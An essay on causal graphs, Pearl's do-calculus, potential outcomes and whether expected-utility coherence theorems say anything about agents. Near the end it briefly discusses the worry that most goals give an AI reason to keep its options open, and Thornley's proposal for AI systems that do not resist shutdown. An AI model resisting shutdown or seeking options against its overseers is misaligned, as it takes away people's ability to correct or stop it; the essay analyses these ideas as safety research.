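In 1913 the philosopher Bertrand Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, connects this remark with the symmetry of physical equations. We can also write Newton's law f = ma as a = f/m or m = f/a. We say that force causes acceleration but not that the ratio of force to acceleration causes mass, and the equation doesn't support this distinction. Farr and Reutlinger (2013), in *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, examine Russell's related argument that the fundamental laws work the same way in both directions of time while causation runs in only one. Russell later grew more accepting of causal terms in science, according to PhilPapers' *Causal eliminativism*.

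The statistician Karl Pearson wanted to replace cause with something measurable. In 1911, 23 years after Francis Galton introduced correlation, Pearson called cause and effect a "fetish" of modern science. He proposed describing the relation between two things with a contingency table, which counts how often each combination of them occurs. But a rooster's crow doesn't cause the sunrise, and the two go together in such a table as reliably as any cause and effect.

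Pearl says that Pearson removed causation from statistics before it was established there, but doubts that one person could have kept it out for so long. He thinks the deeper reason is that statisticians use the language of probability, which cannot express a statement such as "mud does not cause rain". In *Telling and Re-telling History*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2019) openly defend a "whiggish" account of the subject, one that treats the past as progress towards the present view, so their picture of Pearson calls for some caution.

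### From path diagrams to graphs

In 1918, the geneticist Sewall Wright had already taken a different approach, drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and labeling it with a number for the strength of the effect. He calculated the correlation between two traits by multiplying the numbers along each route connecting them, either from one to the other or from a common cause to both, and adding the products. If a common cause affects one trait with strength 0.6 and another with strength 0.5, and nothing else connects them, their correlation is 0.3.

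Henry Niles objected in 1920 that "Causation is correlation" and that nobody could know the right arrows in advance. Wright replied that Niles had misread his purpose. Path analysis calculated the consequences of causes that a scientist already had reason to assume. Wright stressed that it was not a way to infer causes from data, as the philosopher Clark Glymour recounts in *An Outline of the History of Methods of Discovering Causality*.

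Economists later used similar systems of equations, and in 1960 Herman Wold proposed representing an intervention by "wiping out" one of them. Around 1980 statisticians worked out how a graph constrains the probabilities of its variables. In 1993 Glymour, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines published *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which included a general method for predicting the effects of interventions when some variables are hidden. Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) presented graphs as a language for deciding whether a researcher's assumptions are enough to calculate an effect. Glymour describes Pearl's framework as a specialization of his own group's, though neither he nor Pearl is a neutral historian of this work.

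### Interventions as surgery

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, consists of variables joined by arrows that never lead from a variable back to itself. *Can large language models build causal graphs?* gives two conditions for a DAG to be causal. Each arrow must stand for a direct effect, and the graph must include every common cause of any two of its variables. A missing arrow is therefore a substantial claim, because it means one variable has no direct effect on another.

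Pearl also gives each variable an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it. Suppose X affects Y, which affects Z, with Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. To force Y to 0, we replace its equation with Y = 0 and leave the equation for Z unchanged. Z becomes 1, and X stays as it was.

We can rearrange the same two equations as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which describe a system where Z affects Y and Y affects X. If we set Y to 0, we delete Y = Z − 1, so X becomes 0 and Z is unaffected. The two systems have the same solutions as long as nobody intervenes, but they respond differently to an intervention. Pearl therefore defines Y as a cause of Z if, when we replace the equation for Y with a value we choose, the value of Z depends on our choice.

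Pearl's answer to Russell is that although the equations of physics are symmetrical, "A causes B" and "B causes A" are claims about deleting different equations. He grants that causation disappears from a model of the entire universe, because nobody is left outside to intervene. Its direction can also depend on which part of the world we choose to study. If we study an object held in front of a person's eyes, the hand's movement changes the path of the light, but if we study the person's brain, the light causes the hand to move. Pearl therefore justifies the use of causation in ordinary science, but he doesn't show that it belongs to fundamental physics.

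Standard probability notation can express observing a variable but not setting it. The probability that it rained given that we see wet grass, P(rain | wet grass), is high. Pearl writes P(rain | do(wet grass)) for the probability that it rained if we wet the grass ourselves. This equals P(rain), because wetting the grass doesn't affect the weather. The do-operator, do(x), deletes a variable's equation from the causal model and sets the variable to x.

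### The kidney stones

A study by C. R. Charig and colleagues compared ways of treating kidney stones. Treatment A covers open surgery, and treatment B covers closed procedures. These are the success rates, as given in *Simpson's paradox*:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

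Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones, but B did better overall. Reversals like this are known as Simpson's paradox. This one happened because doctors used A for 77% of the large stones, which are harder to treat, and for only 24% of the small ones.

In the graph, arrows run from stone size to treatment, from stone size to success and from treatment to success. To find the effect of giving everyone A, we delete whatever normally determines the treatment, including the arrow from stone size. The mix of stones then stays as it was among all 700 patients, of whom 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. This gives:

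P(success | do(A)) = 0.51 × 81/87 + 0.49 × 192/263 ≈ 83.3%

P(success | do(B)) = 0.51 × 234/270 + 0.49 × 55/80 ≈ 77.9%

Averaging the groups in this way is called adjusting for stone size. After the adjustment, A is better by about five percentage points, whereas the raw totals made it look worse by about five. We are assuming that stone size is the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of success. If surgeons also preferred A for healthier patients, we would have to adjust for health as well.

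Suppose the same counts came from a different experiment. Researchers assign two drugs, A and B, by tossing a coin, and the rows of the table record each patient's blood pressure a month later, with low replacing small stones and high replacing large ones. Blood pressure is low in 77% of patients given B and 25% of those given A. An arrow runs from the drug to blood pressure and none runs into the drug, so intervening on the drug removes no arrows. The raw comparison, 78% for A against 83% for B, is therefore the right one, and B is the better drug. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide the benefit that B produces by lowering it.

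We could not learn which situation we are in from a larger sample of the same kind, because both graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables and so can fit any table. We know to hold stone size fixed because the stones were there before the treatment, and we use the graph to bring that knowledge into the calculation. Pearson's proposal fails here because two different causal relations can produce the same contingency table.

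Definitions based only on association have the same weakness. Steven Julious and Mark Mullee, who reanalysed the kidney-stone data, said that confounding occurs when the exposure and the outcome are both strongly associated with a third variable. Charig (1995) quotes this definition in his reply, *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*. Stone size meets the definition, but so does blood pressure in the imagined drug trial.

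Adjusting for everything doesn't work either. In 1965 a statistical reviewer named Brownlee proposed, roughly, that smoking causes lung cancer if the two stay associated when we hold every other variable fixed. Glymour points out that two unrelated things would pass this test if one of the variables held fixed were an effect of both. If a hospital admits people only for flu or a broken leg, for example, any patient without a broken leg must have flu, so the two conditions are strongly associated among the patients even if they are unrelated in the town.

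A route between two variables is any chain of arrows joining them, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable fixed blocks every route through it, unless two arrows on the route point into it, making it a common effect. A common effect blocks the route until it or one of its own effects is held fixed. Under the back-door criterion, holding a set of variables fixed is enough to measure a treatment's effect if none of them is an effect of the treatment and together they block every route to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

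### The do-calculus and its completeness

Sometimes adjustment is impossible because nobody has measured the relevant variable. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that some gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer, and nobody had measured such a gene. Pearl's do-calculus deals with such cases through three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain do. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, state them as follows, with small letters for the values of groups of variables:

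1. We can ignore an observation, so that P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W block every route between Y and Z once we delete the arrows into X.
2. We can exchange an action for an observation, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W block every route between Y and Z once we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. We can ignore an action, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W block every route between Y and Z once we delete the arrows into X and the arrows into those members of Z that do not lead to anything in W.

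The kidney-stone calculation takes two of these steps. By ordinary probability, P(success | do(A)) is the average of the success rates for each stone size under do(A), weighted by how common each size is under do(A). Rule 2 lets us replace do(A) with observing A in each success rate, and rule 3 lets us drop do(A) from the probability of each size, because treatment doesn't affect stone size.

In Pearl's version of the smoking case, smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and the hidden gene affects smoking and cancer but not tar. The rules then give

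P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σₜ P(t | smoke) Σₛ P(cancer | t, s) P(s),

where t runs over tar and no tar, and s over smoking and not smoking. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, adjusted for smoking. The outer sum weights it by how often smokers have tar, which measures smoking's effect on tar because the gene has no part in that step. Nothing in the formula refers to the gene. Pearl warned that this would not end the argument, because the two sides might disagree about whether smoking also causes cancer in some way that does not involve tar.

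Pearl conjectured that his rules were sufficient for every problem of this type, and in 2006 two teams independently proved it. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta published their proof in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl were the other team, and they extended the result to effects within a subgroup in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*. If the graph and the observed probabilities determine an effect, some sequence of the rules produces a formula for it. If no sequence does, no other method can, because two models with the same graph and observed probabilities give different values for the effect.

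These theorems cover data in which all the visible variables appear together, and later proofs extended them to certain combinations of experiments. Kivva and colleagues found that the rules are no longer complete when the data come in arbitrary pieces. In their example, X affects W, Z affects T, and a hidden factor links X and Z. One survey records X with Z, another X with T, and a third Z with W, and the goal is to work out how W and T are associated. In a simple case where every variable is either 1 or −1, the strengths of the surveyed associations are c, bc and ac. The strength of the association between W and T is abc, which equals (ac)(bc)/c. If c is 0, the answer is 0, but the formula divides by zero. The surveys always contain enough information to determine the answer, but no single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division covers every case, and the rules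 can produce only such formulas.

The exception is narrow, at least in this example, where only one value of c causes it. It is still a reason to be careful with the word "complete". Kivva and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously given a general definition of completeness for the do-calculus, and that earlier authors had established it through particular algorithms. Their definition agrees with the older results where those apply.

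### Uses beyond the first purpose

Suppose another hospital treats small stones in 80% of its cases and is otherwise the same as the one in the study in every relevant way. We replace the weights 0.51 and 0.49 with 0.8 and 0.2, and predict success rates of about 89% for A and 83% for B. If the hospitals also differ in the skill of their surgeons, the prediction fails, and a graph that marks where they differ shows why. In 2020, Sanghack Lee, Juan Correa and Elias Bareinboim published a general method for combining observations and experiments from different populations.

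Graphs also help when records are missing. Suppose many patients with large stones never return for a check-up. If stone size alone affects who returns, the success rates within each size are still correct, and we can adjust as before. But if patients stay away because the treatment failed, the recorded rates are too high. Santtu Tikka and colleagues extended the search for formulas to data from several incomplete sources, and Amir Mohammad Abouei and colleagues studied unrepresentative samples.

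A statistician could do either of these calculations without drawing a graph. The formalism adds a procedure that works on graphs too complicated to judge by eye, and that procedure depends on the theorems. By the standard that separates reusing a theory from borrowing its vocabulary, these are real extensions.

### Finding agents in a causal graph

Some agent theorists have used causal graphs to define agency itself. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that exactly fits a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any device could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price.

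The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse goes left instead.

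Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding a second layer to the graph, with variables for the rules, such as the chance of slipping, that govern the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese. An arrow from the rule for the cheese to the rule for the mouse's choice means that the mouse adapts when the cheese moves.

A further experiment separates goals from means. If we make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. So it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, but it wants the cheese for its own sake. Two algorithms use experiments like these to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals.

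Surprisingly, a thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) is usually not an agent once training stops, though the training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them. Someone who thinks a trained program is obviously an agent could reasonably count this against the definition.

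They also prove that their algorithms find the right decisions and goals, assuming that every agent in the system responds to each experiment with the choice that maximizes its expected score. The proof therefore applies to idealized agents from decision theory and does not show that the definition fits people or bacteria.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), a paper inspired by this work, raises a more technical objection. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller includes the extra layer of rules, although the models with and without that layer describe essentially the same system. The paper instead uses ordinary causal graphs and gives a degree of goal-directedness rather than a yes or no, based on how well we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal. Both approaches rely on causal graphs, as do later theorems that capable agents must learn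 causal models. The graphs are therefore useful for stating theories of agency, but the dispute over the mouse shows that they do not settle which theory is right.

### Are potential outcomes the same idea?

Many statisticians and economists use a different formalism for cause, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1974. In it, each patient has two potential outcomes, one under treatment A and one under treatment B, and the effect for that patient is the difference between them. We observe only one of the two, so researchers estimate the average effect over a group and state the assumptions that justify the estimate.

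We can derive potential outcomes from structural equations. To find a patient's outcome under A, we set the treatment to A in the equations and solve them, keeping everything else about the patient the same. In this sense the two formalisms can express the same claims.

The do-operator by itself expresses less than the full equations do. Suppose half the patients recover under each of two treatments, so P(recovery | do(A)) and P(recovery | do(B)) are both 0.5. Each patient might have the same result under either treatment, or every patient might recover under exactly one of them. To distinguish these cases, we need each patient's pair of potential outcomes or the full equations. Shpitser and Pearl also noted in 2006 that probabilities under do cannot express certain direct and indirect effects.

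In *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, De Lara (2023) observes that most of the literature treats the two frameworks as equivalent. He shows that a structural model and a potential-outcome model can fit the same observations but imply different answers about what would have happened, and that in some real problems the usual assumptions generally prevent the two models from matching.

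Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise are happier. One researcher assumes that exercise improves mood and assigns each person two potential moods, one with exercise and one without. Another draws a causal graph with an arrow from mood to exercise, so in this model forcing someone to exercise leaves their mood unchanged. Both models fit the survey. Potential outcomes and causal graphs are equivalent as languages, but two models of the same data can still disagree about the effect of an intervention.

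This agreement counts in favour of both approaches, because they started from different problems. Rubin began with the analysis of medical and educational studies, and Pearl with programs that reason about uncertainty. Relations between the camps have also been too poor for either to have imitated the other out of politeness, and Pearl recalls leading statisticians dismissing graphs as "non-scientific ad-hockery". But both sides take the randomized experiment as their model of a causal question. If that is the wrong way to think about some causes, they would probably share the mistake, so their agreement should count for somewhat less, though not as little as if they had shared a teacher.

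The remaining disagreement is mostly about practice. The economist Guido Imbens listed five features that might explain why his field prefers potential outcomes, and Pearl disputed them in a blog post, *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020). *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) argues that economists and others rely too much on standard research templates, which rarely fit a real study exactly, and that a graph helps readers see what a study assumes. It concedes that causal conclusions from observational data always depend on untestable assumptions.

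### Cartwright and Dawid

Surgery makes sense only if we can replace one equation and leave the others alone, a property philosophers call modularity. Nancy Cartwright, in *Modularity*, names Pearl among several authors who take this property to be universal, and argues that "we can have causality without modularity". If a single pump heated both the radiators and the bath water, and nothing could alter one relation without altering the other, the pump would still cause both effects, but no real intervention would correspond to replacing only one equation.

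A related dispute concerns the causal Markov condition, which links causal graphs to probabilities. It requires that, once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects gives us further information about it. Suppose a chemical reaction takes place on half the occasions when a factory is running, and always yields both a product and a pollutant. Even when we know the factory is running, seeing the product tells us that the pollutant is there too, although neither causes the other. This appears to violate the condition. Defenders can answer that the graph has left out a variable for whether the reaction took place. That answer works whenever such an intermediate event exists, but it is hard to say whether one always does.

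Daniel Hausman and James Woodward argued for the causal Markov condition from modularity and from the link between causing something and being able to manipulate it. After Cartwright criticized their argument, they acknowledged gaps and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that the proof was still invalid. Anyone using a causal graph needs a reason to think the condition holds in the case at hand, but does not need it to hold everywhere.

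The statistician Philip Dawid warned against inferring causes from graphs that only describe probabilities. Suppose the data show that A and C are associated, but not once we know B. The graph A → B → C fits this pattern, but so do C → B → A and A ← B → C. When a graph only describes probabilities, Dawid wrote, its arrows are "nothing but incidental construction features" (quoted in *D'ya like DAGs?*, 2021).

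The warning applies especially to programs that search data for causal graphs. Spirtes and Glymour published one in 1991 that returns the class of graphs the data cannot distinguish, and they proved it correct for large samples, assuming no common causes are missing. A user who picks one graph from the class and calls it the causal one is making a claim that the data alone do not support. Pearl's graphs avoid this objection because each arrow is a claim about what an intervention would do, but someone has to supply the arrows.

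Dawid also developed an alternative that avoids potential outcomes. It adds a variable to the graph that records whether a treatment arose naturally or was imposed by an experimenter. In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023), Thomas Richardson and James Robins raise four objections to his version and find that the amended theory has the same formal structure as their own, which puts potential outcomes on graphs. So two theories with different starting points agree again, but only after an amendment, as with incompressibility and Martin-Löf's tests of randomness. That makes the agreement somewhat weaker evidence of insight than one that needed no amendment.

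### Evidence for the definition

The best argument for causal graphs is that one idea, deleting an equation, explains the rooster, the kidney stones and the hospital patients without a separate adjustment for each, so the formalism was not simply fitted to our intuitions. Causal graphs have had less success in determining which event caused a particular outcome, and theorists have proposed one definition after another.

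The case for graphs does not rest on a uniqueness theorem. A squeezing argument, which would need matching sufficient and necessary conditions for being a cause, would be hard to complete. Passing a well-designed test by intervention is a plausible sufficient condition. According to Cartwright, Hausman and Woodward's premise provides only a sufficient condition, because it is that whatever passes a certain test is causal, not that every cause can be used to manipulate its effects. A necessary condition is harder to find. The moon causes tides, though nobody can move the moon. We can delete the moon's equation from a model on paper, but only after accepting that model, whose causal claims are in question.

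Theorists of cause have a check that theorists of agency mostly lack. When a randomized trial is possible, researchers can compare its result with the effect they calculated from a graph, and the two may differ if the graph is wrong.

Glymour's history describes a ten-year trial, published in 1982, in which researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group of middle-aged men to stop smoking. Many reported quitting or cutting down, but the trial found no significant difference in lung cancer. One possible explanation is that those who quit were mostly men whose lungs were already in poor health. The researchers had randomized only the advice, not the smoking itself, so the arrow from a man's health to his smoking remained.

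## When does calling something a utility maximizer say nothing about it?

Expected utility maximization is the most widely used formalism in agent theory. The claim that a system maximizes expected utility is harder to refute than a causal graph, which a randomized trial can refute. People often defend the claim with a famous theorem, but the theorem may exclude a great deal of behaviour or none, depending on how we describe the outcomes.

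### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who supplied the utility scores in Nash's theory of bargaining, proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, such as a 30% chance of a week in Rome and a 70% chance of a week at home. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
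2. Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

We can represent an agent as giving every outcome a number, called its utility, and ranking lotteries by expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Expected utility is the average utility of a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. We can work out the utilities from the preferences. Suppose an agent likes Rome best and home least, and is indifferent between a certain week in Paris and a lottery with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home. If we set Rome's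 utility to 1 and home's to 0, Paris has utility 0.7.

This is a representation theorem, a proof that we can describe anything meeting certain conditions as if it had a certain structure. The agent need not store or calculate any utilities.

When the outcomes are sums of money, the theorem excludes many people's preferences. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a simplified version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m), and doubling both sides gives u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m). No utilities satisfy both conditions. These preferences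 violate independence, because the second choice is the first one with a 50% chance of not getting to play.

### Finer descriptions of the outcomes

The contradiction depends on treating "winning nothing" as the same outcome in every gamble. Someone with these preferences could reply that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse, because of the regret. The two kinds of nothing then have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

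That reply may be sincere, but the same method can excuse any behaviour. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew attention to a construction that treats an entire history, meaning everything a system observes and does, as a single outcome. We give utility 1 to the history the system actually produces and 0 to every other history, so the system gets the highest possible score. A robot that only twitches, because its motors follow a random number generator, maximizes such a function perfectly. If the robot breaks down, it maximizes the function that gives 1 to the history in which it breaks down.

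We can measure the lost content by counting. Suppose a person chooses between each pair of three pizza toppings. Each of the three choices can go two ways, so there are 8 possible patterns. Six of them correspond to a ranking of the toppings. The other two go in a circle, such as choosing onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom and mushroom over onion. No utility function over toppings fits a circle, so the claim that this person maximizes utility excludes 2 patterns out of 8. With more options it excludes far more:

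| Options | Pairwise choices | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 |

If someone chose at random between every pair of ten toppings, their choices would fit a ranking about once in ten million tries. A ranking also lets us predict choices, since the nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 36.

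If we count the occasion as part of the outcome, pineapple offered against mushroom and pineapple offered against onion are different outcomes, and each outcome appears in only one choice. All 8 patterns of choice among three toppings then fit some utility function, as do all 35 trillion for ten toppings, and we can't infer anything about one choice from another.

Describing outcomes more finely is sometimes justified. A polite guest may take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one, because "an apple" and "the last apple" are different outcomes for that guest. We can check this explanation by seeing whether the same guest also leaves the last biscuit. Refining the description after each choice that doesn't fit the theory is intuition-fitting.

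We can test the appeal to regret in a similar way. In a 2026 debate about the independence axiom, one participant suggested a version of Allais's gambles in which the money goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns the result. Regret over the outcome cannot explain the usual pattern in that version, so anyone who still shows the pattern either violates independence or needs another explanation.

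### Purchases that no utility function fits

Economists have proved that a few purchases can be enough to refute the claim that a shopper maximizes utility. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so the shopper chose a $10 basket over a cheaper one. If more fruit is always better, each basket must have a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

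In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that only this kind of conflict can stop a finite list of purchases from fitting some utility function for which more is better. Say that a shopper chose one basket over another if they bought it when the other cost no more. A conflict is then a circle of baskets, each chosen over the next, in which at least one basket was strictly cheaper at the time than the one chosen over it.

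The theorem excludes this shopper only because it requires the same fruit to have the same utility on both days and more fruit to be better. If utility could depend on the day, any purchases would fit some utility function. If we dropped the condition that more is better, any purchases would fit a function that gives every basket the same score.

A shopper who spends the whole $10 but divides it at random, with fractions of a fruit allowed, would usually pass the test. The two purchases conflict only if the shopper buys more than 3⅓ of the 5 oranges that $10 would buy on Monday and more than 3⅓ of the 5 apples it would buy on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so a random shopper fails the test one time in nine. Two consistent purchases are therefore weak evidence for utility maximization, and a long list of consistent purchases at varied prices is much stronger evidence.

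Afriat proved that any purchases that fit such a function must also fit one with diminishing returns, where each extra apple adds no more than the one before. So no finite list of purchases can refute the assumption of diminishing returns, though some can refute utility maximization itself.

### What avoiding sure losses implies

Many people in AI safety have used expected utility to predict how advanced AI will behave. Yudkowsky's essay presents the main argument, which starts from losses anyone would recognize. Someone with the circular taste in toppings has a slice of mushroom pizza. They pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap for free to onion and back to mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and one penny less. They have followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here keeping the original slice, is better in some respect and equally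 good in the rest.

People with Allais's preferences can lose money in a similar way. A coin toss will decide whether they get nothing or get the option a switch is set to, either a sure $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch from the sure million to the 90% chance. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back.

Yudkowsky concludes that if we cannot see a powerful AI losing things pointlessly, it will look to us at least approximately like an expected-utility maximizer. He compares the various results to spotlights all shining on the same structure. He also admits that his demonstrations are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than proofs, and that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation.

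In one of his examples, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget cares only about the number of lives saved. If he buys a $1 million transplant that saves one person but refuses a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, no single price per life fits his choices, and he could have saved more people for less money. The argument rules out these choices because it specifies in advance that he wants to save lives, and that assumption gives it its content. Even when his choices are consistent, the argument does not show that he has a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

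Shah replies that the conclusion is also true of the twitching robot. The robot maximizes a utility function over histories, and nobody can exploit it because it has no preferences to exploit. The worry about AI concerns goal-directed behaviour, which Grace (2021) describes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An agent can be representable as a utility maximizer without behaving this way.

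Predictions about what a maximizer will do also depend on what we count as an outcome. Suppose a program can go left into a closed room, or right into a corridor that leads to either of two other rooms. If we give the three rooms random scores, the best one is on the right two times out of three, so most programs that care about rooms will choose the corridor. This is a small version of the argument that most goals give an AI a reason to keep its options open. But suppose the program cares about histories instead, and can either spin or stand still in the left-hand room. Then there are two histories on the left and two on the right, and if we score them randomly, the program is equally likely to go either way.

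Defenders' most modest reply to Shah is that Yudkowsky's argument was only about agents that already pursue goals, and that expected utility is the right model for them. Shah mostly agrees, and objects instead to readers who take the theorem to show that AI systems will have goals. Grace argues that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour without guaranteeing it. This is plausible for a system that already has some goals, since its other habits may waste resources that those goals could use, but the twitching robot has no goals that its twitching could set back.

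A more recent answer appeals to training. An AI system trained by trial and error gets low reward for running in circles, so training will tend to remove odd preferences for particular histories. This is a good reason to expect capable AI systems to behave as if they rank outcomes, but it depends much more on how people train AI than on the theorem about utility. Shah had allowed for reasons of that sort.

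### Utility that depends only on the end

John Wentworth and David Lorell defend coherence by restricting what utility can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that moves deterministically between states and whose utility depends only on the final state. They prove that some patterns of behaviour are then optimal only if every final state has the same utility, a case they set aside as trivial.

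A robot in a house with three rooms has one move left, and from any room it can stay or go to either of the others. A policy gives, for each starting room, the room the robot will be in after the move, so there are 27 policies. If the robot always stays put, then in the kitchen it chooses the kitchen over the bedroom and the study. For that choice to be best, the kitchen must have at least as much utility as each of them. The same reasoning applies to the other rooms, so all three must have equal utility. The theorem therefore excludes this policy, along with the policy of always moving to the next room in a fixed cycle. It excludes exactly the 6 policies that lead from the three rooms to three different rooms. Each of the other 21 is best for some utility function that distinguishes between rooms.

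Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we can also reward each move, calling the robot a utility maximizer no longer rules out any behavior, because we can reward whatever it does. In their view, the question is whether we can model a system as maximizing utility over some specific kind of thing, not over anything at all. They compare this to electric fields, where we can produce any field by placing charges freely, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges.

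The restriction is an improvement, but it works only if different routes can lead to the same final state. If the carpet keeps the robot's footprints, "in the study, having come from the kitchen" and "in the study, having stayed there" are different final states. Each of the 27 policies is then best for some utility function, so the theorem again excludes none of them. The real world keeps many such records, so a theorist has to declare that some differences in the final state do not matter and defend that judgment separately. Wentworth and Lorell also warn that their proof breaks down if the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

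### Agents that break an axiom and lose nothing

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, posted as EJT) challenges an earlier step, the theorems that coherence arguments usually start from. These supposedly show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley checked the cited theorems and found none with this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments, which derive the laws of probability from a ban on sure-loss bets, restrict beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

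Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

Such a person seems open to exploitation. They start with the egg and a dollar, trade both for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this rule, the person keeps the album, because they like the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar they gave up. Thornley proves that an agent with this rule never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive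 and it knows which trades are coming.

Wentworth had earlier suggested swapping only for something strictly better. That rule also keeps the agent from losing the dollar, but it fails when the agent can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. The agent refuses the first swap and is left with just the egg, when it could have had the dollar too.

Some readers objected to the title of Thornley's essay. There are certainly theorems about consistent agents, and several of them fit Yudkowsky's looser formula that avoiding a certain kind of loss gives an agent a certain kind of consistency. That part of the dispute is mostly about a word. A harder challenge was to describe a powerful and useful AI system with incomplete preferences. Thornley said he was working on it, and in 2024 he proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown.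 An AI that lacks a preference between stopping today and stopping tomorrow has no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other. This only partly answers the challenge, because it is a design and not yet an example of a powerful system that works this way.

Independence faces a similar objection. Someone with Allais's preferences can choose a plan before the coin toss and stick to it, which avoids paying the second penny. Critics object that after the toss this person acts against what they then prefer. Thornley's rule for the egg and the album avoids that problem, so the case against completeness seems stronger.

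Together, Thornley's and Shah's arguments seriously weaken the original coherence argument. The theorem rules out an agent that nobody can exploit if the outcomes are just the egg, the album and the dollar, and it rules out no agents if the outcomes are complete histories. To connect expected utility with avoiding losses, a theorist needs a description of outcomes under which the theorem rules out only agents that lose something, and a reason for choosing that description other than getting the desired result.

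### Naming something the theorem excludes

One way to test a theorem about agents is to ask for an example of a system it excludes. If nobody can describe one, the result is vacuous, however difficult the proof. This test is equally useful for the good regulator theorem and the free energy principle, a very general theory of how living things persist.

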